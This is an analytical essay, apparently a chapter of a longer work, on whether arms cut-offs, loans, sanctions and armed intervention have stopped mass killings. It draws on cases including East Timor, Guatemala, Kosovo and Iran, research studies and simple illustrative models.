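An army that buys its weapons abroad still needs the seller for spare parts and ammunition, and many buyers also rely on foreigners for training and maintenance. A supplier can stop providing these within days, whatever the ruler's subjects think, which gives it clear, direct leverage. But suppliers often have their own reasons to keep a client armed, as the United States did with Pakistan in 1971 and Russia did with Syria.

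How soon a cut-off hurts depends on what the army has in store and who else will sell to it:

**months until shortage = stock / (monthly use − monthly resupply from others)**

Suppose an air force has spare parts for 2,000 hours of helicopter flying when its supplier cuts it off, and it flies 500 hours a month. The parts will last 4 months. If another country supplies parts for 300 hours a month, the air force uses only 200 hours' worth of its stock each month and can continue for 10 months. If that country supplies parts for all 500 hours, the air force never runs out. A massacre may take only days, so in a short campaign a cut-off works mainly by making the ruler and his generals fear what they could lose later.

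### East Timor in September 1999

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in 1975 and annexed it the next year. In January 1999 President B. J. Habibie offered the East Timorese a vote between autonomy within Indonesia and independence. Militias soon began attacking likely supporters of independence, and *East Timor Crisis* (Niksch 1999) cites evidence that the Indonesian army had recruited and armed them. Shortly before the vote, US President Bill Clinton warned Habibie in a letter that he would hold him responsible if the army failed to control the militias, according to APSN (1999), an Asia-Pacific solidarity network.

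On 30 August, 78.5 per cent of voters rejected autonomy. The UN announced the result on 4 September, and within hours the militias began killing people and burning towns, often while soldiers and police watched or helped. In *Ending Mass Atrocities*, Smith and Jarvis (2017) used testimony to East Timor's truth commission to date the killings day by day, and found that most took place between 5 and 11 September.

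On 7 September Habibie declared martial law, which put General Wiranto, the defence minister and armed forces chief, in charge of the territory. Western governments were still reluctant to threaten Indonesia. *US priority is to maintain good ties* (Becker and Shenon, 1999) reported on 9 September that Washington was resisting direct threats of sanctions because it valued its relationship with a mineral-rich country of more than 200 million people.

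American policy began to change that same day. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, met Wiranto alone for forty minutes. The Pentagon suspended contacts between the two armed forces and said Blair had delivered the news (U.S. Defense Department's *Defense Department Regular Briefing Sept. 9*). Blair also left written talking points, which appear in a since-declassified cable, the U.S. State Department's *CINCPAC Meeting with General Wiranto* (1999). In them, he urged Wiranto to accept a multinational force and warned of lasting damage to Indonesia's foreign relations, but did not mention arms sales or loans. Censors removed other parts of the cable.

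Indonesia still refused to accept foreign peacekeepers. *A general squeeze and Habibie succumbs* (Jenkins, 1999) reports that Wiranto told Habibie on 9 September that the army would not accept them before a national assembly met in October or November. Habibie also rejected a foreign force when he met envoys from the UN Security Council. The IMF, which was helping Indonesia recover from the 1997 Asian financial crisis, put a planned mission on hold and suspended talks on its programme.

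On 11 September Clinton suspended arms sales, and Wiranto visited East Timor at the same time as the UN envoys. According to UN sources cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Indonesian Military Reportedly Hit a Dead End*, he came away convinced that his soldiers there were out of control. He also realised that his commanders had not persuaded the envoys that the army was innocent. General Henry Shelton, the most senior American officer, pressed him in a late-night phone call.

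On 12 September Clinton said American support for future economic assistance would depend on Indonesia's conduct (Scoop's *Clinton September 12 Remarks at CEO Summit Breakfast*). That night Habibie invited international peacekeepers, with Wiranto standing nearby. The Security Council authorised the force on 15 September. The European Union suspended arms sales a day later, too late to have influenced Habibie's decision. Australian-led troops landed on 20 September.

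By then most of the killing had stopped. Smith and Jarvis credit martial law, under which Wiranto replaced units close to the militias with troops from elsewhere. The new commander moved the militias into Indonesian West Timor without fighting them. Some testimonies lacked exact dates, but too few to explain the fall in killings. Flight and deportation may also have reduced the killings, since more than 200,000 of about 890,000 East Timorese ended up in West Timor and many others hid in the mountains.

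### Did arms or money change Jakarta's mind?

Habibie declared martial law two days before the United States suspended military contacts, so the suspension cannot have prompted that decision, though earlier warnings may have. The suspension and the threat to Indonesia's loans may still have made Wiranto enforce martial law more seriously. Both forms of pressure came within three days of Habibie's reversal on peacekeepers, so timing alone cannot show which mattered more.

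Much more money was at stake in the loans than in the arms sales. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and EU Suspend Military Ties With Indonesia* reported outstanding orders for American arms of about $40 million through the U.S. government and $400 million from companies, though only $7 million of the government equipment was still undelivered. Holland's *Clinton suspends U.S. military sales to Indonesia* (1999) reported that the White House expected the suspension to affect about $100 million in purchases. The Christian Science Monitor's *What made Indonesia accept peacekeepers* listed $5.9 billion in support for that year's budget and up to $8 billion in debt rescheduling, together more than 30 times the value of all the American arms orders.

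The threat to cut off arms was also weak because the United States had already carried out much of it. Congress had ended one training programme in 1992, though it later allowed a restricted version, and had banned exports of light weapons in 1994. Huntley and Hayes (2000), in *East Timor and Asian Security*, point out that each tie Washington cut was one it could no longer threaten to cut. They also doubt that the loans gave outsiders much leverage over the army, which would have suffered less than most of Indonesian society if the loans had stopped.

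The loans probably mattered more to Habibie. He could govern without the support of the East Timorese, but he needed Indonesians' support because he faced a presidential election after the deepest recession in a generation. The financial pressure therefore worked partly through his need for their support. The Indonesian economist Pande Radja Silalahi told The Christian Science Monitor that most economists in Indonesia thought the threat of sanctions was a bluff, but that Habibie used it against the generals.

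Indonesia's generals may also have valued their relationship with the American armed forces more than any particular arms shipment. Wiranto later told the US defence secretary that he had heard from Shelton, Blair and another American general before Indonesia invited the force (U.S. State Department, *SECDEF Call on General Wiranto*). He may have been flattering his visitor, but the Australian scholar Clinton Fernandes also argues that policy changed once the Pentagon applied pressure (reported in Davidson 2019, *US knew Indonesia intended to stop East Timorese independence*). The generals did not lose the relationship for long, because the United States resumed some military contacts in May 2000.

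### The weapons Washington kept sending after 1975

The United States had much more leverage over Indonesia's arms supply when the occupation began. Declassified records in *A Quarter Century of U.S. Support for Occupation* (Simpson, 2005) show that Indonesia invaded East Timor with almost entirely American equipment. Some troops came ashore in American landing craft and others parachuted from American planes. US law allowed Indonesia to use such equipment only for defence.

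In January 1976 the State Department stopped approving new deliveries without announcing a suspension. The American ambassador, David Newsom, proposed planning ways to keep supplying Indonesia if Congress cut off aid, including through friendly countries with compatible equipment. By April an Indonesian general was telling American officers that his forces were short of ammunition of all calibres and needed helicopters. A cut-off could have had the greatest effect at this point, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger decided to resume approving deliveries, as a May memo records.

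In May 1978 President Jimmy Carter approved the sale of 16 A-4 attack jets to Indonesia, which was bombing areas of East Timor held by the resistance. East Timor's truth commission later concluded that American weapons had been crucial to Indonesia's intensified campaigns from 1977. It estimated that by 1999 up to 180,000 people had been killed or had died of starvation and other effects of the occupation, according to Simpson's *East Timor truth commission finds U.S. "political and military support were fundamental"* (2006).

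The commission saw American pressure in 1999 as proof that Washington had leverage it could have used earlier. But President Suharto had a much firmer hold on power in the 1970s than Habibie did in 1999, and his economy was growing. He could also buy arms elsewhere, and Britain agreed to sell him Hawk jets in 1978. Cutting off American arms in 1976 might have slowed the campaign while Indonesia looked for other suppliers, but it might not have ended the occupation.

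### Guatemala after the United States cut aid

Guatemala's army lost its main supplier, the United States. In 1977, after the Carter administration criticised Guatemala's human rights record, the Guatemalan government rejected further American military aid that came with conditions. Congress then barred new aid. Israel supplied rifles and transport planes and later helped Guatemala produce ammunition, while Argentina and Taiwan provided training.

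The killing became much worse. The UN-backed truth commission estimated that more than 200,000 people died or disappeared in Guatemala's civil war of 1960 to 1996, and attributed 93 per cent of the abuses it documented to the state. Almost half of the recorded abuses took place in 1982. The commission concluded that the army committed acts of genocide against Mayan groups between 1981 and 1983.

The American cut-off was never complete. Some earlier orders still arrived, and companies sold Guatemala civilian helicopters, which the army armed in some cases. President Ronald Reagan's administration approved trucks and jeeps in 1981 and helicopter parts in early 1983. By then the restrictions had left the army short of parts and grounded many of its helicopters. But soldiers could destroy a village with rifles and fire, and the army had forced hundreds of thousands of peasants into patrols that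 sometimes joined in the killing. An arms embargo puts less pressure on a government that kills with simple weapons and local labour.

### Arms imports and repression

Statistical studies mostly test whether arms and military aid make repression worse, not whether withdrawing them would stop it. Shannon Lindsey Blanton's *Instruments of Security or Tools of Repression?* (1999) compared developing countries from 1982 to 1992 and found that governments that imported more arms carried out more torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. But the imports need not have caused the abuse, because a government may also buy weapons when it is planning a crackdown.

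*Arming the Peace* (Sullivan, Blanken and Rice, 2020) examined the aftermath of 171 internal conflicts between 1956 and 2012 and linked both military aid and arms transfers to more repression. The researchers argue that a government with foreign military support has less need to compromise with its own people.

Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu came closer to isolating cause and effect in *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots* (2015). They compared more than 900 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005 to see whether violence changed more around army bases when American military aid rose. If yearly attacks rose from 10 to 18 near bases and from 10 to 13 elsewhere, for example, their method would attribute the extra 5 attacks near bases to the aid. They also used American military aid to other regions to predict aid to Colombia, because aid to those regions did not depend on events in Colombia.

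"Bases, Bullets, and Ballots" found that when US military aid to Colombia increased, attacks by right-wing paramilitaries, who often worked with the army, rose more near army bases, while guerrilla attacks did not change. This is good evidence that the aid increased illegal violence. It does not show that suddenly cutting the aid would have reduced violence by the same amount, since the paramilitaries already had weapons and drug money.

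### The Leahy law

The United States has tried to stop supplying abusive units without cutting off whole governments. The Leahy law, first passed in 1997, bars American assistance to a foreign security unit if there is credible information that it has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as murder, torture or rape. Assistance can resume if the government takes effective steps to punish those responsible. Separate provisions cover the State and Defense departments. Officials check units, and often individual trainees, before they receive assistance.

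In the early 2010s these checks approved about 90 per cent of cases, rejected about 1 per cent and suspended most of the rest. The low rejection rate may mean that embassies put forward few abusive units or that the checks miss them. In 2003 the United States suspended aid to a Colombian air force unit over the 1998 bombing of the village of Santo Domingo, which killed 17 civilians. Yet Colombian soldiers went on to murder thousands of civilians and present them as guerrillas killed in combat. A Colombian tribunal has put the number of victims from 2002 to 2008 at 6,402.

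The US Leahy Law bars aid to foreign military units implicated in gross human rights violations, but it does not cover weapons that a government buys with its own money. A government can also direct the aid to approved units and fund the others itself. Political interests affect enforcement too. In 2024 the State Department found that five Israeli units had committed gross violations before the war in Gaza, but it kept all five eligible after deciding that Israel had taken adequate steps. Former officials accused the department of applying a looser standard to Israel, which the department denied.

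### Putting pressure on an armed group's backer

The RSF, the Sudanese paramilitaries who carried out the El Fasher killings, have few direct ties with Western governments, so outsiders who want to cut off their weapons have to press their suppliers. In January 2024 UN experts said there were credible accusations that the United Arab Emirates was flying arms to the RSF through Amdjarass in eastern Chad. In May 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan and concluded that the Emirates had almost certainly re-exported them.

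The Emirates deny arming the RSF and said the flights to Chad carried humanitarian aid. Sudan accused the Emirates of complicity in genocide at the International Court of Justice, but the court dismissed the case in May 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction, without deciding whether the accusations were true. That month the US government proposed selling the Emirates more than $1.4 billion in helicopters and fighter-jet parts, and senators failed to block the sale. The United States could have withheld the equipment, but the Emirates are a rich investor and military partner.

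Rwanda has less to offer its critics. UN experts estimated in 2024 that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were in eastern Congo supporting M23, a rebel group led largely by Congolese Tutsi. Rwanda denies backing M23 and says it is defending itself against a militia with roots in the 1994 genocide. Several donors suspended aid to Rwanda in 2012 after similar accusations. M23 collapsed in November 2013 under attack from Congolese and UN troops, apparently after Rwanda had reduced its support. The group took up arms again in 2021.

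M23 captured Goma and Bukavu, the largest cities in eastern Congo, in early 2025. The United States sanctioned a Rwandan minister that February and the Rwandan army itself in 2026. Sanctions on an army threaten things its commanders need, because they can discourage foreign companies from supplying it and complicate its paid peacekeeping work abroad. The US sanctions came too late to stop M23 from taking the two cities, but they gave Rwanda a reason to withdraw its support for the group.

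A government that arms a foreign militia may depend heavily on its own people, but this dependence does little to protect people in the country where the militia fights. Their safety depends more on whether anyone is willing to confront that government, and on whether the militia can find another backer.

### Home-built drones

Cheap drones could weaken this leverage because they need less support from a foreign supplier than a fighter jet, which needs foreign parts for decades. A small attack drone may cost a few hundred dollars and fly only once, and Ukraine has shown that a country at war can assemble such drones by the million. In the formula for shortages, domestic production has the same effect as resupply from another country, so an army never runs out of drones if production keeps up with use.

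Suppliers can also speed up this change by cutting a customer off. In 2020 Canada suspended exports of camera systems for Turkish drones after Azerbaijan used the drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. Turkey then switched to a camera system from a Turkish company.

Home-built drones still contain imported motors, batteries and chips, many of them from China, so some of the leverage shifts from arms exporters to electronics exporters. That leverage would be harder to use because the same parts go into toys and farm equipment, smugglers can move them easily, and a government can store years' worth in a warehouse. A government planning to use drones against unarmed people would need far fewer than Ukraine uses against an army, so even a small stock could last a long time. Autonomous guidance would also reduce the need for pilots, and so for foreign instructors, who might refuse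 to train them.

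## Has armed intervention, or the threat of it, stopped mass killing?

A foreign army can end a massacre by driving out the ruler's forces or removing him from office, even if he never changes his mind. Three invasions did this between 1971 and 1979. Threatening to invade or bomb costs less and directly pressures a ruler by making him fear for his own safety, but cases where a threat alone stopped the killing are much harder to find.

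### India, Vietnam and Tanzania

In 1971 Pakistan consisted of two territories about 1,600 kilometres apart, with India between them. A party from East Pakistan had won the national election of December 1970, but the military government, dominated by West Pakistanis, refused to hand over power. On 25 March 1971 the army began killing students, Hindus and the party's supporters in East Pakistan. Estimates of the deaths over the next nine months range from 26,000, according to an official Pakistani inquiry, to 3 million, according to Bangladesh. About 10 million people fled to India.

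India wanted the refugees to go home and stood to gain from the break-up of a rival it had already fought twice. It trained and armed Bengali guerrillas. After Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, India launched a full invasion, and the Pakistani army in the east surrendered on 16 December. In the days before the surrender, Pakistan's forces and their local allies rounded up and murdered many leading Bengali intellectuals.

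Most governments opposed the invasion. The UN General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and withdrawal, and President Richard Nixon, who was using Pakistan as a channel to China, sent an aircraft carrier towards the Bay of Bengal. The Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty with India in August, vetoed ceasefire resolutions in the Security Council until India had almost won.

Vietnam invaded Cambodia on 25 December 1978 and captured the capital, Phnom Penh, two weeks later. The invasion ended the rule of the Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that had taken power in 1975. Under the Khmer Rouge, between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people had died from execution, starvation, forced labour and disease. Vietnam went to war over repeated Khmer Rouge raids on its border villages, which had killed thousands of civilians, rather than over the deaths in Cambodia. It also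 wanted to replace a hostile ally of China with a friendly government.

Vietnam suffered heavily for this. China invaded northern Vietnam in February 1979 and fought there for about a month. Many other governments stopped giving Vietnam aid, and the Khmer Rouge continued to represent Cambodia at the UN, later as part of a coalition. Vietnamese troops stayed until 1989, fighting Khmer Rouge forces that China armed through Thailand.

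Idi Amin, who seized power in Uganda in 1971, also brought about his own defeat by attacking a neighbour. His government had killed perhaps 300,000 people by October 1978, when his army invaded north-western Tanzania and he announced that he was annexing the area. President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania already loathed Amin and had sheltered Milton Obote, the president Amin had overthrown. Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles drove Amin's army back and took Kampala in April 1979, although Libya had sent soldiers to defend him. The leaders of Sudan and Nigeria criticised Tanzania for interfering in another African country, but no government punished it, and several were glad to see Amin go. The invasion ended Amin's killing, but Obote returned to power after a disputed election in 1980, and his army killed many thousands of civilians while fighting rebels.

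All three invaders justified their actions mainly as self-defence, and each had suffered from the conduct of the government it attacked, through raids, an invasion or large numbers of refugees. Pol Pot, the Khmer Rouge leader, might have stayed in power much longer if he had killed only Cambodians and left the Vietnamese alone. A ruler who avoids harming his neighbours therefore has less to fear than these cases suggest.

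Invasions have also ended only some mass killings. *Assessing the Anti-Atrocity Toolbox* (Conley-Zilkic, Brechenmacher and Sarkar, 2016) cites research on how 37 campaigns of mass atrocity ended. About a third stopped when the perpetrators had carried out their plans and another third when they lost militarily. In the rest, a military stalemate allowed more moderate leaders to gain influence. Any such count depends on which cases it includes. SSRC's *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy* argues for including killings that stopped short of genocide, which could show what makes perpetrators turn back.

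### Fighting the killers or staying neutral

In 2005, before his work on publicity and sanctions, Krain studied armed intervention in state-sponsored mass murders from 1955 to 1997. According to ScienceBlog's *Direct military interventions can slow or stop genocide*, he found that only interventions that openly challenged the perpetrators reduced the severity of the killing. Even one country acting against them made a measurable difference in a typical case, and each additional country improved the odds further. Impartial interventions seemed to have no effect.

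Broache and Cronin-Furman, whose work on publicity covered 1975 to 2008, found a smaller benefit, and only where perpetrators chose their victims by ethnic identity. Peace Science Digest reports that, in their hypothetical case, a hostile intervention raised the chance of the killing becoming less severe from 16.5 per cent to 22 per cent, or about one extra improvement in 18 cases. Hostile intervention had no clear effect on politicide, in which victims are chosen for their politics, and neutral intervention had no clear effect on either kind of killing. The researchers had expected hostile intervention to work better against ethnic killing because soldiers can more easily tell victims from perpetrators when the two belong to different ethnic groups.

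Kathman and Wood (2011), in *Managing Threat, Cost, and Incentive to Kill*, came to a different conclusion about neutrality. In data from 1955 to 2005, killing rose shortly after outsiders intervened, but impartial interventions did most to reduce it in the long run. They argue that governments commit mass killings when they feel threatened and expect to lose less by killing than by the alternatives. An outside force has to convince the perpetrators that they cannot succeed, which takes time, and until then its arrival may frighten them into killing faster.

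If they are right, the length of a campaign matters a great deal. Suppose a government kills 1,000 people a month. Foreign troops arrive, and the killing doubles for three months, then falls to 300 a month.

| How long the killing would have lasted | Deaths without intervention | Deaths with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 7 months | 7,000 | 7,200 |
| 24 months | 24,000 | 12,300 |

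The intervention saves lives only if the killing would otherwise last more than about seven months. A slow civil war may last that long, but the Rwandan genocide of 1994 took about 100 days, and governments have crushed urban protests in less than a week.

The studies may disagree partly because they covered different periods and measured effects over different lengths of time. Conley-Zilkic and colleagues point out that the most recent case in Krain's 2005 study was Bosnia, which came before the UN regularly ordered its peacekeepers to protect civilians. They found more research supporting neutral peacekeeping than supporting military action against the perpetrators, but much of it covered civil wars in general. The selection effect also matters, because governments prefer to attack armies they expect to beat, and peacekeepers often arrive after the warring sides have agreed to stop fighting.

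Intervention against a government may be most dangerous before the killing has begun. In a 2015 study that Conley-Zilkic and colleagues describe, DeMeritt found that it reduced deaths once governments were killing civilians, but made killing more likely if it came earlier. Early intervention in support of the government made killing less likely, apparently because a government that feels secure has less reason to order a massacre. Such support may be hard to accept as policy, since it means helping a ruler who is thinking about killing his people and could leave him stronger if he later does so.

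Some interventions protect a particular area instead of trying to defeat the perpetrators. In April 1991 American and allied troops created a safe haven for Kurds in northern Iraq and enforced a no-fly zone above it. The Kurds lived in a compact territory, and the Gulf War had just badly damaged Saddam Hussein's army. In Bosnia the UN declared six safe areas but did not send enough troops to defend them. All six came under attack, and two fell. Bosnian Serb forces captured one of these, Srebrenica, in July 1995 and killed about 8,000 men and boys.

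### When the hope of rescue encourages revolt

Intervention could also cause killing. Kuperman argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that governments usually commit genocidal violence in response to an armed challenge. If a vulnerable group expects foreigners to rescue it, its leaders may start a revolt they could never win alone. Kuperman calls this moral hazard, a term from the economics of insurance for when protection against a risk makes people take more of it, as when a driver with theft insurance parks on a dangerous street.

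Suppose rebel leaders value independence at 100, expect the government's retaliation to cost their people 20, and have a 5 per cent chance of winning by themselves. On average, revolt leaves them worse off by 15:

**0.05 × 100 − 20 = −15**

Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that foreign forces will help them win, though too late to prevent the retaliation. Their total chance of victory rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, and revolt becomes attractive:

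**0.335 × 100 − 20 = 13.5**

Two out of three such revolts would still fail, and civilians would suffer retaliation every time. Some rebel leaders might even provoke retaliation deliberately, because pictures of dead civilians make foreign help more likely. Kuperman compares this to insurance fraud.

He tested the argument by interviewing leaders in Bosnia and Kosovo. Bosnian Muslim officials told him they had expected foreign governments to defend Bosnia once they recognised its independence. In early 1992 the Muslims withdrew, with American encouragement, from a plan to divide the country into ethnic cantons. They then declared independence, although their military preparations would not be complete for months. The United States had hoped that recognition would deter the Serbs, but it did not intend to fight for Bosnia. Tens of thousands of Muslims died in the more than three years before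 outsiders intervened decisively.

### Kosovo in 1998 and 1999

Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia. In 1989 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic took away its autonomy, and his government then removed many Albanians from state jobs. They responded by boycotting elections, refusing to pay taxes and running their own schools and clinics. Milosevic needed little of what they withheld, so he could tolerate this for years, and they had no strike or tax revolt left to threaten him with.

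In late 1997 a small armed group, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), began repeatedly shooting Serbian police. Serbian forces attacked villages they suspected of sheltering the KLA, and killed several hundred civilians in 1998. Hashim Thaci, one of the group's founders, later said the rebels had expected this: "We knew we were endangering civilian lives, too, a great number of lives." Other Albanians told Kuperman or reporters that provoking Serbia was the way to bring in NATO, the Western military alliance.

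The first serious threat worked for a time. In October 1998, the American envoy Richard Holbrooke warned Milosevic that NATO would bomb, and Milosevic agreed to a ceasefire and withdrew forces from Kosovo so that people who had fled into the mountains could return before winter. The KLA then moved back into the territory the Serbs had left and renewed its attacks, and Milosevic resumed his campaign.

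In early 1999, at talks in Rambouillet, France, Western governments demanded much more of Milosevic. Their proposed agreement would have let NATO troops move freely throughout Yugoslavia and, as Kuperman reads it, given Kosovo a referendum on independence after three years. The Albanians signed it, but Milosevic refused. NATO began bombing on 24 March. Within weeks, Milosevic's forces had driven about 850,000 Albanians out of the province and displaced most of the rest inside it. They killed about 10,000 Albanians.

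Once NATO started bombing, Milosevic had less to lose from expelling the Albanians and so less reason to wait, and NATO could do little to stop his troops from the air. He may have planned the expulsions anyway. Serbian forces had begun new operations before the bombing, and a UN tribunal later convicted senior officials of taking part in a common plan to drive Albanians out.

After 11 weeks of bombing, Milosevic accepted terms somewhat milder than the Rambouillet agreement and withdrew his forces from Kosovo. By then the bombing had caused billions of dollars of damage and killed hundreds of civilians, Russia had stopped backing him, and NATO was discussing a ground invasion. Nearly all the Albanian refugees went home, and Albanians then drove out most of Kosovo's Serbs. NATO had reversed the expulsions, but most of the killing had happened during the bombing.

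Kuperman believes that Serbia might have defeated the rebellion in autumn 1998, with a few hundred deaths, if Holbrooke had not forced it to stop. Nobody can know whether he is right. The same government had supported Serb forces that committed atrocities in Bosnia, and a defeated KLA could have returned with more recruits. Kuperman also suggests that the West could have warned the rebels it would not help them while offering Milosevic incentives to restore Kosovo's autonomy. Several European governments offered such incentives in 1997, but without American support.

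### Replies to the moral hazard argument

Kuperman's interviews are unusual because the rebels openly admit to the strategy he describes. But most of them spoke after they had won, and may have made their plans sound more deliberate than they were. He also cites a 1993 press report that some Kosovo Albanians were already counting on foreign intervention, so the Kosovo accounts are less likely to be a product of hindsight. Still, two wars in one region are not enough to show how common such planning is.

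Kuperman's claim that most victims' groups first challenged the state rests on older research. He counts at least 30 cases that fit this description in one list of 44 genocides and politicides from 1943 to 1988. Another study linked strong, popular guerrilla movements to an eighteenfold increase in mass killing. Kuperman acknowledges that the causation could run the other way, because massacres drive people to support guerrillas. Armed revolt is also rare. In 1995, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups were fighting a substantial rebellion, although intervention had become more common since the Cold War.

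Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell*, used a formal model to ask whether intervention could deter rulers without encouraging rebels. In the model, intervention encourages rebels less if the outside power is fairly neutral between the two sides and has ways to punish leaders who order atrocities other than helping their enemies. A rebel leader then cannot expect foreigners to win the war for him. Kydd and Straus conclude that under well-designed rules, a stronger commitment to intervene would reduce atrocities overall. This conclusion depends on outsiders following those rules, but NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, for example, greatly helped the rebel Kosovo Liberation Army.

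Kydd made a similar distinction in a model of the Syrian civil war, which had by then killed more than 400,000 people. In the model, strengthening the rebels until they matched the government would prolong the war and lead to more atrocities, while punishing the government for attacks on civilians could help under certain conditions. The United States came close to the second approach in 2013, when it threatened air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, but the threat covered only chemical weapons. President Bashar al-Assad agreed to give up his declared chemical weapons, but his forces kept killing civilians with bombs, shells and starvation, and used sarin again in 2017.

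### Iran from protest to war

Protests over Iran's failing economy began on 28 December 2025 and spread to more than 100 cities, where many people called for the end of the Islamic Republic. On 2 January President Donald Trump warned that the United States would come to the protesters' rescue if the government killed them. He had shown that he was willing to use force when American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the day after his warning US troops captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

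The killing peaked on 8 and 9 January. The Revolutionary Guard and the Basij, a militia it controls, fired on crowds with rifles, machine guns and shotguns. The government shut down the internet and blocked calls from abroad, so outsiders learned the scale of the killing only gradually. On 13 January, after the worst days had passed, Trump told Iranians that help was on its way and urged them to take over their institutions.

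Estimates of the number killed vary more than tenfold.

| Source | Reported deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, 21 January | 3,117 | Called 690 of the dead terrorists |
| HRANA, 23 January | At least 5,032 | More than 4,700 were demonstrators |
| HRANA, by late March | More than 7,000 | Was investigating thousands more |
| Two senior health ministry officials | About 30,000 | Unverified |
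| Donald Trump, 27 February | At least 32,000 | Unverified |
| International Centre for Human Rights | 43,000 | Unverified |

The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), based in the United States, confirms deaths through a network of activists in Iran. Gambrell (2026) reported in *Iran's top prosecutor denies Trump's claim 800 prisoners were spared execution* that HRANA's figures had been accurate in earlier unrest, while the government had undercounted deaths or not reported them. Confirming a death often takes weeks, so HRANA's total can keep rising even if the killing has slowed.

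Trump had set two red lines for using force: the killing of peaceful demonstrators and the mass execution of prisoners. Iran crossed the first, and he did not attack. Instead he announced that Iran had halted planned executions, and he later put the number of people spared at 800. On 23 January a senior cleric in Tehran compared Trump to a dog that only barks, and Iran's top prosecutor, Mohammad Movahedi, said that Trump's claim was "completely false" and that the judiciary had made no such decision. Gambrell noted that Movahedi's comments hinted that the number came from Iran's foreign ministry.

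In mid-January the United States also imposed sanctions on officials it blamed for the crackdown, and the European Parliament called for the European Union to list the Revolutionary Guard as a terrorist organisation. American warships moved towards the region. In February American and Iranian officials held talks about Iran's nuclear programme. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, announced a breakthrough on 27 February. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials.

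During the war, Iran began executing people from among the tens of thousands it had arrested in the January crackdown. The first were Saleh Mohammadi, a 19-year-old wrestler, and two other young men, Mehdi Qasemi and Saeed Davoudi, who were hanged on 19 March for allegedly killing two police officers during the protests. The judiciary's news agency said they had confessed. Amnesty International called the trials grossly unfair and said Mohammadi had told the court that he confessed under torture. By late March the group Iran Human Rights had documented at least 27 death sentences against people arrested in the protests, and about 100 more detainees faced charges that could carry the death penalty (the Los Angeles Times' *A wave of executions is feared in Iran after 3 young men*).

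### Did the American threat save anyone in Iran?

Trump's threat did not prevent the massacre, which began in earnest within a week. The threat might have reduced the number of deaths, but no evidence shows this. It could even have led the government to act faster. Kuperman observes that some governments respond to a likely intervention by trying to finish off a rebellion before foreigners arrive. Iran had time to do this, since the aircraft carrier Trump sent was still in the Indian Ocean two weeks after the worst of the shooting.

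Moral hazard probably explains only a small part of what happened. The protests began over prices and the currency several days before Trump promised a rescue, and most of the protesters were unarmed, unlike the rebels Kuperman studied. Trump's promise may still have persuaded some people to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. An appeal from Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, to demonstrate on 8 and 9 January may have done the same.

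The case that the threat delayed executions is stronger. Officials had talked of rapid trials and death sentences, then gave conflicting accounts of whether they would execute protesters, as the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, noted with concern. The authorities hanged no protesters until the United States had attacked and could no longer use the attack as a threat. Movahedi's denial does not settle the matter, because a prosecutor would be unlikely to admit to taking orders from Washington.

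The timing of earlier hangings weakens this case. In 2022 Iranians protested over the death of Mahsa Amini, whom the police had detained for allegedly wearing her headscarf improperly. Iran hanged the first of those protesters on 8 December, 83 days after the protests began, although Washington had not threatened to bomb it over their treatment. In 2026 the first hangings came 81 days after the protests began. The courts may have needed about that long in both years. Iran had far more detainees in 2026, so it might have hanged some of them sooner without the threat, but the dates don't show an unusual delay. The government was not holding back from executions in general either. It reportedly executed at least 1,500 people in 2025, about four a day and about 50% more than in 2024.

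The shooting most likely slowed because it had worked. By the time Trump promised help on 13 January, the government had killed thousands of people and cleared most of the streets. It then turned to mass arrests, and HRANA counted more than 27,600 detainees by 23 January and over 50,000 after six weeks. The arrests continued as the American fleet approached, although a government that feared an attack might have been expected to release prisoners or at least stop arresting more people.

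### What a threat is worth once it has been carried out

The earlier formula for the outside cost of killing left out the danger that foreigners might attack a ruler whatever he does to his people. Allowing for it gives:

**deterrent effect = (chance of attack if he kills − chance of attack if he does not) × cost of the attack to him**

Suppose an attack would cost a ruler 10 and he would gain 3 by killing. The chances in the table are invented.

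| Situation | Chance of attack if he kills | Chance if he does not | Deterrent effect | More than his gain of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders care only about the killing | 50% | 10% | 4 | Yes |
| They may also attack over weapons | 50% | 40% | 1 | No |
| They are already attacking | 100% | 100% | 0 | No |

Iran's leaders had reason to see themselves in the second situation in January. Israel and the United States had bombed the country seven months earlier over its nuclear programme, and Trump's warnings in late January were about a nuclear deal. Sparing the protesters would not have removed the danger of another attack, and it might have increased the danger of being overthrown at home, which Iran's rulers may have feared more. Mahmood Amiry-Moghaddam, the director of Iran Human Rights, told the Associated Press that the rulers saw their own people as the main threat to their survival.

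After 28 February the United States and Israel could still have threatened to do worse, or offered to stop bombing if Iran ended executions. In Kosovo, NATO told Milosevic that the bombing would end if he withdrew his forces, so he still had a reason to comply once it had begun. But the United States and Israel had gone to war mainly over Iran's nuclear programme and missiles, so Iran's surviving leaders could not expect sparing a few dozen prisoners to end the war.

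The attack also killed the man who had ordered the January massacre, but the repression continued. American and Israeli aircraft bombed the security agencies believed responsible for the crackdown, yet by late March the authorities had detained scores more people (Los Angeles Times). In East Pakistan, Cambodia and Uganda, by contrast, foreign soldiers had captured the capital and disarmed or scattered the forces that did the killing. Bombing can kill a ruler and his commanders, but it leaves many of their men still armed and working in police stations and prisons under new superiors.

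Khamenei's death might deter other rulers from killing protesters if they believe he was killed for doing so. But if they believe Israel and the United States would have attacked anyway, his death gives them no reason to spare their own people and a strong reason to acquire weapons that would keep foreign aircraft away.

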